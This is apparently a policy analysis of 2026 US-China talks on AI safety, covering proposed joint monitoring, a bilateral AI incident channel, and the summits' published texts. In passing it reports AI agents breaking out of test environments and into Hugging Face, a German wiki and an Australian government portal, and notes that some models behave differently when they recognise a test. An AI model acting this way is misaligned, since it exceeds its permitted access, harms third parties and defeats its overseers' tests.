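Before the summit, conservatives in Washington worried most that the United States would make concessions to China. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a Heritage Foundation paper published the day after the distillation accusation, Harding (2026) expected AI guardrails to come up. He advised officials to doubt that guardrails they could not enforce or verify would "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior". He also wanted them to refuse any deal that sent China more advanced chips or weakened existing export controls.

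Self-policing, at least as Reuters described it, would do badly on his test, because Chen's source mentioned no inspections or penalties. Joint monitoring might do slightly better, because a government that received technical traces of an attack could compare them with its own records. It could not tell, however, what the other side had left out.

In Congress, Senator Blumenthal had objected in May that a channel with China would probably lead to intellectual property theft, and the agencies' accusation gave that worry more substance. Members were also considering several bills to limit sales of high-end chips to China and close loopholes used by smugglers, according to Harding. These bills limited what Bessent could credibly offer in talks with He Lifeng, since Nikkei's sources said that Beijing wanted to reopen the question of chip controls at the summit.

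### Chinese arguments about American motives

China officially responded to Amodei on 14 September. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, and called on everyone to work together. The commerce ministry went further and called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan objected that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Trump had just rejected the essay's main proposal, and his administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The ministry had a better case on chips, because the United States already restricted exports and Congress was considering further limits.

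State media developed the same theme. On 13 September, an editorial in the *Global Times*, a newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*, described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. The next day the newspaper published the views of three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as a technology that decides national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". A state newspaper chose these three, so they are not an independent sample of Chinese opinion, but Xiang identified a real difficulty in the essay.

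In July, before the September proposals were public, some Chinese commentators argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July (Asia Times, 2026). A *Global Times* commentary on 26 July said that American "panic" made sense, and that Washington now hoped to keep its advantage for as long as possible rather than knock China out of the race.

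The order of events does not support this explanation well. Trump and Xi had discussed an official AI dialogue in May, two months before the Shanghai conference and the release of Kimi K3. Washington became interested in talks because of Mythos, an American model. Fear of Chinese progress could still have influenced the agenda later, since Reuters' source listed a future Chinese equivalent of Mythos among Washington's worries. In May, Bessent had said the reverse, that China was willing to talk only because the United States was ahead.

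Chen Xia, a columnist based in Shandong, predicted that the talks would produce "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". He thought Trump wanted a political success before the midterm elections in November and would not compromise on access to technology. He also accused Washington of using the talks to promote global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. Chen Xia and Harding both expected unenforceable promises, but each thought the other country would benefit from them.

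The suspicion that safety measures are meant to hold China back applies more to Amodei's essay than to the two American proposals. As reported, neither joint monitoring nor self-policing would limit how powerful a Chinese model could be. Chinese officials still had reason to be wary, because the same source had listed US fears of a Chinese equivalent of Mythos and US complaints about distillation among the subjects for the talks.

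Two independent analysts explained why Beijing might hesitate. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, told Lim and Kok just after the New York talks that China saw America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem, meaning its hope of widening the gap between the two countries. Trump's remark about winning AI supports that description, though the *Global Times* commentary in July, with its talk of hard-fought fronts, suggests that the mindset was not only American. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wanted to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

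### Whose agents were they?

"It is now or never," Triolo told Reuters, calling this the most critical moment for talks. In July he had thought that a first meeting might settle little more than basic terms, so he was probably stressing the urgency of the talks rather than predicting that they would achieve much.

Khalid also wanted the talks to succeed, and he worried that American grievances would ruin them. He pointed out that neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the takeover of the German wiki had involved "a Chinese model, a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese engineer". He thought joint monitoring and self-policing addressed a problem both countries had, while distillation was an American complaint that could keep Washington from getting either.

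Khalid expected critics to cite the spying campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. He noted that this operation also used an American model, and that the company that sold access to it caught the hackers, while export rules did not. He concluded that both governments should write rules on what AI companies must detect, record and report. He also doubted that Washington could persuade China to give up hacking abilities that the United States was preparing to use itself.

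Khalid is right that the United States had more to explain than China did in the summer of 2026, which is a good argument against an agenda that treats China as the only source of danger.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing how well they could hack. That does not make the American fear of a Chinese Mythos unfounded, because the fear was about what Chinese models might do later. Chinese labs would have good reason to run similar tests on models of similar ability, and nothing about OpenAI's failure suggests that they would contain the models better. The incidents may even make the American concern more reasonable, since they showed that an accident could happen without a hostile government or a careless customer.

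The absence of known Chinese incidents is weak evidence too. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode until outsiders had found it. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to regulators within hours, but those reports can stay inside the government, so a Chinese lab could have had a similar accident without anyone in Washington hearing about it.

The spying case only partly supports Khalid's argument. The model was American, but Anthropic concluded that the people choosing the targets worked for the Chinese state, and a bank that had lost its data would care more about who attacked it than about where the model came from. Khalid also points out that the vendor caught the hackers, but that depended on their using a model the vendor ran rather than an open-weight model they had downloaded.

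## From two proposals to an incident channel: New York and Washington, 20 September to early October

Four officials who normally dealt with trade or finance met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. Bessent brought Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and He Lifeng brought Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator. The bank lent them the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close much of midtown, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). JPMorgan took no part in the talks, which lower-ranking officials continued on Monday.

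The meeting also covered tariffs. Greer announced that the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had discussed in May, could now begin work, and said the two governments were still deciding which "nonsensitive" goods might get lower tariffs. He also said they had kept export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment out of the talks. China had tried to reopen those controls more persistently than anything else. Leaving them out probably made it easier to reach some agreement on AI, since Bessent did not control chip exports and Congress was considering tighter limits, but it also gave the Chinese side less to gain.

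Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he said, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026), an Associated Press report. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Unlike the two ideas in Reuters' story two weeks earlier, this proposal came from an official speaking on the record. Lim and Kok noted that Bessent did not explain how the mechanism would work. He also said that the two sides had established an AI dialogue, which might meet again in about two months.

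The Chinese side said much less. Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. Xinhua listed AI-related issues alongside trade and called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, but did not mention an American proposal or report what either government wanted on AI.

On 24 September, the day Trump received Xi at the White House, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had agreed to a dialogue and an emergency line for AI safety incidents, as Bessent had said. The ministry still avoided the question. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, referred the reporter to what China had already published about the trade consultations and suggested asking the department responsible, according to the Chinese technology news site TMTPost. Chinese officials may have been saving the announcement for Xi's visit, or they may still have been negotiating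 the text.

The visit ended on Friday 25 September. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote that day that the two presidents had finished without a formal AI agreement. The White House published the outcome of the visit a few hours later.

### Two versions of one agreement

The White House released its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11:29 p.m. Washington time on Friday. China's foreign ministry published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) about seven hours later. AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the lease of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo.

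| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
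| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No mention of a new term |

The sentences match so closely that officials probably negotiated a common text, and each government then put in its own name for the technology. Both governments had now committed in writing to the same two things, a firmer outcome than in May, when the only official confirmation of an AI dialogue came from a Chinese spokesman answering a question. Both also wrote of the "next" exchange, so they seem to have counted the New York talks as the first.

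The wordings differ slightly on timing, since a meeting in October would have satisfied the White House's but not China's. The White House also treated the dialogue as already existing, as Bessent had on 20 September, while the Chinese ministry wrote of agreeing to set it up.

The two governments also differ over the new name for AI. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had used "super intelligence" in his speech to the United Nations that month. He uses it for AI in general, while AI researchers use "superintelligence" only for a system far more capable than people at almost everything. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to the change. But the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's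 visit* (2026). Xi may have gone along with the term in conversation without expecting his government to adopt it, or the White House may have overstated what he accepted.

In practice the two names probably cover the same incidents. But a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an ordinary criminal using a basic chatbot had nothing to do with super intelligence, and the published texts contain no definition that would settle the argument.

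Each government then assured its own side that it had conceded little. Kratsios wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. On 28 September a foreign reporter told Guo that China had long favoured broad international cooperation on AI, including ethical rules and human control, while the Americans wanted something limited to safety and warnings between particular parties. The reporter said the new arrangement looked more like the American idea and asked whether China was changing its position.

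Guo did not answer directly. He said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI and that China was "also" willing to keep talking to the United States through the government dialogue, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik. The reporter was right about the form of the agreement, which was bilateral and narrow. But both governments could accept a line between them without changing their positions on UN rules, which China campaigned for and Washington opposed.

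Foreign Minister Wang Yi also described a promise that was not among the ministry's eight outcomes. He said the two leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Xi had suggested much the same to Trump during their meeting on Thursday, according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent had called for something similar in May, when he spoke of keeping powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. Neither Wang nor Xi said what the two countries would do to prevent misuse.

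### What became of the September agenda

None of the American aims that Reuters' source had listed at the start of the month appeared in its original form in what the two governments published about AI.

| Reported American aim | Official texts of 26 September | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks | Absent | Recast as a channel for reporting incidents |
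| Labs policing themselves | Absent | Trump signed an accord with American companies on 29 September |
| Labs sharing information to prevent attacks | Absent | Governments would share information instead |
| Distillation of American models | Absent | Bessent raised it publicly on 3 October |
| A Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos | Absent | No public result |

The monitoring proposal changed the most. Joint monitoring would require both governments to keep looking for attacks and compare what they find. A notification channel only requires each government to tell the other about something it already knows, and the published texts do not specify when it would have to do so. The channel's subject is broader, though, because an "incident" need not be a cyberattack, so it could cover a case like the German wiki.

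Bessent later gave some evidence that the concerns behind joint monitoring had reached the Chinese. *指中國｢產業蒸餾｣只是偷成果! 美財長：AI模型Kimi洩共軍武器計畫* (張, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk on his interview with Axios, says he and He Lifeng discussed AI agents beyond anyone's control and non-state groups considering cyber and biological weapons. This does not show that he proposed joint monitoring. He may have proposed it and been refused, or his government may have settled for notification before the meeting. Reuters' source may also have overstated an early version of the notification mechanism. No official has said which of these happened.

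The international agreement no longer included the labs, and no Chinese lab signed Trump's accord of 29 September. At the end of September, OpenAI and DeepSeek were no closer to exchanging warnings than they had been at the start of the month.

Distillation was never likely to be included in a joint text, because China would have had to sign an accusation against its own companies. George Chen of The Asia Group thought the two governments could discuss distillation and the military use of AI at later meetings, once they trusted each other more. Leaving both out of the first agreement was sensible if the aim was to reach one.

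### What a working channel would need

To use an incident channel in time, the two governments need to decide who calls, about what, and how soon. By early October they had published none of these decisions. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other.

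Governments made such decisions after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, when they adopted a convention on the early notification of nuclear accidents. The United States and China both joined later. Under the convention, a country must inform others "forthwith" if an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect their safety. The message should include the time, place and likely cause of the accident, and each country names a contact point.

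Both governments would first need to name the people who receive the messages. Beijing is 12 hours ahead of Washington in summer, so a message sent at midday in one capital arrives at midnight in the other. The recipients would also need to know how to act on a warning. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel, but the Treasury does not investigate most cyberattacks, and He Lifeng's office does not run China's networks. If a warning about a Chinese hospital went to the Treasury, an official there would still have to find the right people at CISA, the FBI or an AI lab. The two governments could avoid that delay by connecting their cybersecurity agencies directly, though some officials would dislike giving their main cyber adversary such a link.

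They would also need a threshold, meaning a rule for deciding which incidents to report. Bessent's description on 20 September was the nearest thing to one in public, since he spoke of incidents that could affect national security. The written agreement is looser and mentions only "incidents". The summer's cases show how much the choice matters:

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a private company, without any known Chinese victim. American officials could reasonably have decided that this was none of China's business, although programmers in China also use software and models from the site.
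- In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews. A government was the victim, but it was neither of the two governments on the line.
- The German wiki had almost no users. Under any threshold based on damage it would not count, yet it was an early sign that agents were getting out of OpenAI's tests.

If the threshold is low, officials will receive many messages about minor events and may stop reading them carefully. With a high threshold, the channel would go unused for months or years, and the people at either end would get no practice.

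Classifying incidents would help with this, because officials could then mark each message with a level of urgency. Nuclear regulators use a scale from one to seven. An AI scale could separate a contained accident from one that is still spreading, and an incident affecting a hospital from one affecting a hobbyist's website. The categories should not be based on who was responsible, since nobody knows that at the start. Officials would need a "cause unknown" category, which they would probably use most often.

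The time limit is the part of the agreement that depends most on companies. In the hypothetical Chengdu hospital case, the greatest danger came on the second day, so a warning within a week would be of little use. Chinese regulators should hear of a serious incident within hours, but the US has no general rule requiring American labs to report one. The US government could promise to notify China within 24 hours and fail to do so because nobody had told the White House about the incident.

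For that reason, the labs' absence is a practical weakness in the channel as well as a lost item on the September agenda. Lim and Kok identified private-sector involvement as a key element missing from the proposal. On the day Hugging Face announced the break-in at the company, a US official using the channel would have had nothing to send, because OpenAI had not yet realised that its agents were responsible.

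Finally, the two governments would have to agree on what happens after a message arrives. The receiving country could promise to acknowledge it within an hour, look for the account or computers involved, or wait before retaliating. The 2015 cyber agreement required each side to answer requests for help in a timely way, but the texts of September 2026 don't require a reply.

Nuclear notification also has the advantage that a large release of radiation is much harder to hide than an AI incident. Instruments in Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted that anything had happened, so governments know that others will find out. Other countries may never notice a runaway AI agent, or may not realise whose it was.

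### How much the analysts hoped for

Most analysts who commented in September and early October welcomed the channel but doubted how much it would do. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was among the more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that it could become the first mechanism between the two countries specifically for managing AI crises. He thought it could help establish facts and intentions early on, when the danger is that one side misreads the other. He wanted named contacts, emergency procedures and a classification of incidents.

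Sun also argued that the two governments did not need to trust each other first, only to accept that they shared certain weaknesses. George Chen called the New York meeting a success but thought that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". The United States and China agreed within a week to set up a line, without much trust. Trust will matter more when the first serious message arrives, because the government that receives it will have to decide whether to believe it.

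Chen may also have spoken too soon when, the day after the New York talks, he called the notification mechanism an "initial outcome" that other countries might copy. China had not yet said whether it accepted the idea, though his description was accurate five days later.

Manoj Harjani of RSIS in Singapore considered the mechanism a confidence-building measure that both countries could easily achieve. He doubted whether they would use it effectively, and expected little to change in the competition between them.

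On 6 October the Brookings Institution held a discussion in Washington about what the November meeting could achieve. Kyle Chan, who had told Nikkei a month earlier that he had "very low" expectations of the talks, proposed starting with "selective sharing". The two governments would begin by sharing limited information about incidents that worried them, including cases already public, instead of negotiating a detailed list of what each must disclose, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). The Hugging Face incident would be an obvious first case, because OpenAI has already published a technical report on it and neither government would have to reveal a secret.

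Chan's approach would avoid months of argument over definitions, but a government that chooses what to share can leave out the incidents the other side most needs to hear about. It seems a sound way to start, provided both governments treat it as practice for something stricter. Chan also thought it mattered that the talks were official, because Chinese experts and officials could engage properly only with a "green light from the top".

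Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought the best near-term result might fall "short of cooperation" but still restrain the rivalry a little. He suggested technical exchanges on problems that engineers in both countries face, such as how to build a test environment that an AI model cannot escape and how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment in July. Sheehan hoped that in November the two governments would make the dialogue regular and create some way to communicate about fast-moving cross-border incidents. Chan considered both feasible.

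James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, warned against treating any of this as arms control. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations would need. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. The channel is consistent with his advice, since it doesn't limit anyone's models or require inspections.

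### Calls that nobody answered

Reporters compared the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and China have set up crisis lines before, with results that give reason for caution. They opened a direct line between their presidents in 1998, and it failed its first serious test the following year.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington said the bombing was an accident caused by faulty maps and targeting, but many people in China never accepted that explanation. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, as Lim and Kok recall, and President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from President Bill Clinton for a week. By then crowds had attacked American diplomatic buildings in China.

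Two years later an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing there. American diplomats spent hours trying to find a senior Chinese official who would speak to them. The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone line in 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

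The equipment worked in these cases, but Chinese officials chose not to answer, or lacked the authority to do so before their leaders had agreed on a position. Refusing a call was also a way to show anger. An American who wants to explain an accident quickly will see a refusal as dangerous, while a Chinese official may think that answering would let the United States off too lightly.

An AI incident might cause a crisis like the one that followed the Belgrade bombing. One country accidentally does serious damage to another and tries to explain, but the victim suspects it was deliberate. If an American lab's agents shut down a Chinese hospital, the US government would be making much the same call that Clinton made, but with weaker evidence, because log files are easier to fake than maps.

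Calls have sometimes got through. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an attack by the United States. General Li Zuocheng took a call from his American counterpart, General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, who told him that no attack was coming. No one had died, neither side had been publicly humiliated, and the two men had spoken before.

That example supports the claim in the title of Kelly and colleagues' commentary that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". The original hotline between Washington and Moscow shows what such a habit can look like. It opened in 1963 as a teleprinter link, so each side could read, translate and think before replying, and the operators exchanged test messages every hour. An AI channel could work similarly, with technical staff sending written reports about minor incidents every few weeks. The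 presidents would not have to speak by phone, and officials could answer routine messages without first deciding whether to forgive the other side.

The channel is therefore most likely to work for small accidents that neither government ordered, and least likely to work after a disaster with many victims, when it would matter most. The two governments may recognise this problem in their military relations too. The Chinese readout of 26 September also says that their armed forces will sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", 18 years after the defence ministries agreed on their own hotline.

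Politics outside AI could also keep the habit from forming. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit extended the trade truce by two months from its 10 November expiry date and otherwise produced no major breakthroughs. A trade quarrel in January could easily leave messages about AI incidents unanswered.

### Bessent's account of why China came round

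On 3 October Axios published an interview in which Bessent explained China's interest in the channel. He said the Chinese had woken up over the previous 60 days and might not have realised how powerful their own open models were. According to 張, he also said that many Chinese models had 80 or 90 percent of the ability of American ones and were spreading around the world without regulation.

Bessent said that Moonshot's Kimi model believed it was Claude and sometimes said so. He also said that the data it had sent to Anthropic sometimes included weapons plans belonging to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and that this data had impressed the Chinese. He described all of this as public information, but Newtalk's report of the interview gives no date for the weapons plans and cites no document.

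A model that calls itself Claude was probably trained on Claude's answers, since models repeat what is in their training data. This supports the charge of distillation, but it does not prove that Moonshot copied Claude on purpose, because Claude's answers are also all over the internet. Calling itself Claude also cannot make a model send anything to Anthropic.

If the story is true, the plans most likely reached Anthropic because people connected with the PLA typed or uploaded them to Kimi, and Moonshot's systems forwarded their requests to Claude to collect its answers. This is an inference that would fit the American agencies' accusations of 8 September, but Bessent did not describe this route.

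The claim is awkward for both governments. If true, it would mean that a leading Chinese lab had leaked military secrets to an American company while copying its product. Chinese officials would then have a strong reason to control what their labs send abroad and less reason to let them exchange warnings with American labs. Anthropic faces the question of how the treasury secretary knew what Chinese users had sent to Claude. The company may have reported it, or an intelligence agency may have found out in some other way. Either would confirm the Chinese suspicion that anything an American lab receives can end up with the American government.

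There are good reasons to doubt that the Kimi incident changed many minds in Beijing. Chinese officials had already agreed to an AI dialogue in May, and Lizzi Lee traced their shift to Mythos, months before the 60 days Bessent mentioned. No Chinese official has confirmed Bessent's account. He also had an interest in presenting the channel as the result of American strength, as he had with the talks in May. The Chinese news site Guancha reported the interview under a headline accusing him of smearing Chinese AI.

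He may still be right that Beijing had begun to worry about its own models, since a criminal in China could use Kimi K3 for hacking as easily as one in the United States. But an incident channel would do little about that danger if the attacker ran a downloaded copy, because China would have no more warning of the attack than the United States would.

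## The Shenzhen summit and the state of the proposals in November and December

On 10 November, nine days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, Bessent gave his fullest description of the AI dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private American group. He expected the two governments to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. He also expected them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

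Reuters reported that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, while Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), a summary of the text that the Treasury released, lists it among the things they still expected to do. Both can be right, since governments often agree to set something up long before it works. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), Bessent gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert. More than six weeks after the September agreement, the channel was apparently still a plan.

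According to Newsroom America's summary of the speech, either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving "its models". The September texts had mentioned only "incidents". If Bessent's wording reflects the design, each government would mainly report on models from its own country. That would work for a case like the Hugging Face breach, once OpenAI had realised that its agents were responsible. It would work less well for the hypothetical attack on a Chengdu hospital, because the Chinese victims would learn of the attack first but would not know whose model had carried it out. It is also unclear whether China would have to report an attack by a foreign criminal using a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.

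The exchange on testing was new, at least in public. It came closer to self-policing by labs than anything else in Bessent's plans for the dialogue, because labs do much of the testing before a release. But American officials are unlikely to show Beijing the tests that matter most for cyberattacks, the NSA's classified tests of hacking ability. They could more easily exchange information on how to keep a model inside a test environment, as Matt Sheehan had suggested in October.

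Bessent also warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador, told the same audience that both countries would gain from cooperation and lose from confrontation, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*. Shi and Liu (2026) reported for Xinhua, in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, that the two countries were "currently establishing" an AI dialogue, but left out the alert channel and the exchange on testing. Beijing had no obvious need to hide the channel, since its foreign ministry had announced it in September.

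### What the presidents said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This was one sentence in a readout that also covered trade, drugs, fraud, migration and Taiwan.

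Xinhua's Chinese version is longer and includes a remark by Trump that the English version omits. He said the two countries should cooperate more on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua used the Chinese translation of "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, when paraphrasing Trump, and the ordinary Chinese word for AI when paraphrasing Xi. This suggests that Beijing was willing to quote Trump's term without adopting it, as it had been in September.

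The table compares the readout with the television interview Bessent gave the next day, which Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

| Subject | Chinese readout, 19 November | Reuters on Bessent's interview, 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models before release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Human control | AI should always remain under it | Both presidents agreed on it for major military decisions |
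| Incident channel | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AI-directed cyberattacks | Not mentioned | Attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models |

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a more ambitious result, that the presidents had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It quoted the phrase without saying who had used it. Neither version of the Chinese readout contains the phrase or describes such an agreement, and there appears to be no public White House readout that could confirm it. The phrase may be a loose description of what Bessent said about military decisions. Without a better source, the report is not good evidence of a separate agreement.

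BigGo Finance also reported that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest, without defining it. If so, the presidents left open which incidents the channel would cover.

### Global rules and shared risks

On the day of the meeting, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

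The contrast mattered less for the bilateral dialogue than for Beijing's wider plans. Xi had asked for communication and coordination, which Trump could accept without agreeing to any new rules. China has also sought support for international AI governance through APEC, where Xi proposed a global AI body in 2025. Two days before the presidents met, the Chinese official who chaired APEC's preparatory meetings said members had reached an important consensus on AI but gave no details (Stan, 2026, *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says*).

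Trump's position had shifted a little since September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November he told reporters, "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China. An alert channel easily meets that condition because it does not slow down any lab. A joint standard for testing models would be harder for him to accept if it delayed American releases.

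### Humans in military decisions

Bessent called the agreement on military AI one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. It went further than the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the agreement in three different ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that nobody should launch a major operation "without a human being involved".

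These descriptions would require very different amounts of human involvement. Under the first, a person would have to take part whenever an AI system chose a target. Under the last, a general could approve an operation in the morning and leave every later decision to the system.

The Chinese readout neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's account. Xi's sentence about human control could cover weapons, but it does not mention the armed forces. Xi may have said more in private, or Bessent may have turned a general sentiment into a specific commitment. The evidence for the 2024 statement was firmer because the White House published the wording at the time.

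Even a firm agreement of this kind would do little about the cyberattacks that Washington had wanted to discuss in September. Criminals and runaway agents are outside any military chain of command, and state hackers could easily comply. For example, the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude would have passed Bessent's test because people approved the important decisions.

### The November session and the channel

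In September the two governments promised another exchange in the AI dialogue by the end of November. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. Bessent travelled there with Trump. He Lifeng and Foreign Minister Wang Yi were among the Chinese officials who joined Xi for the talks.

So both governments' lead officials for AI were at the summit, but the accounts of it do not establish that they held a separate session on AI. Neither Xinhua's readout nor Reuters' report on Bessent's interview mentions one or names a delegation for it. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. Officials may also have met privately, which would be reasonable for discussing contact points and technical procedures. After meeting in New York, officials had at least told reporters that AI was on the agenda.

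The same accounts do not show whether the incident channel had started operating after Bessent's speech. They name no contact points and describe no test message or alert. This is only weak evidence that the channel was idle, because governments have good reasons to keep such messages secret. A company whose agents had broken into a foreign network would not want its government to announce it, and a country that had received a warning might not want attackers to know.

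The presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The plan could include procedures for the channel, but the readout gives no deadline or list of subjects.

### A rise in attacks

On 24 November, while the two governments were discussing how to report AI incidents, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The NCSC said that the methods were not new but that AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

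On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. Critical infrastructure means services such as power, water, hospitals and telephone networks.

Both warnings strengthen the case for joint monitoring. When many ordinary attacks use similar tools, defenders can reduce them by exchanging technical traces. The incident channel is less suited to these attacks. If officials reserve it for serious incidents, a thousand small break-ins may never produce an alert, even though together they do more damage than one large one.

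Neither the Chinese readout nor Reuters' report on Bessent's interview describes any joint monitoring. Public warnings provide some of the information that joint monitoring would, since a hospital in Chengdu can also read the FBI's advice. But they come late, and agencies leave out details that would help the attackers.

### Are the attackers using Chinese models?

In his interview on 20 November, Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against the "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Reuters' report includes no example or figure from him. It is plausible that attackers are using Chinese models, because several of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the NCSC found that attackers were using cheap open ones. An attacker who wants a capable model that nobody can switch off would have good reason to download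 Kimi K3.

The NCSC's findings also complicate Bessent's claim. Not all open models are Chinese, and the illicit resale of commercial access presumably includes access to American models. American agencies had already accused Chinese labs of using a similar grey market. Investigators can't infer an attacker's nationality from the origin of a downloaded model, and they often can't identify the model, as Hugging Face found in July.

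His remedy addresses only part of the problem. A stronger American model can help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers reach them, as Britain's AI Security Institute has argued, but it cannot remove a Chinese model that someone has already downloaded. Ordinary precautions would have stopped most of the attacks the NCSC described, so a hospital with old software would gain more from updating it than from an American lead in AI.

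If Bessent was right about the Chinese models, Washington had a stronger reason to work with Beijing, because Chinese labs know their own models best and could help investigators recognise the traces those models leave. But Bessent presented the danger as a reason to stay ahead of China.

### The chip rule

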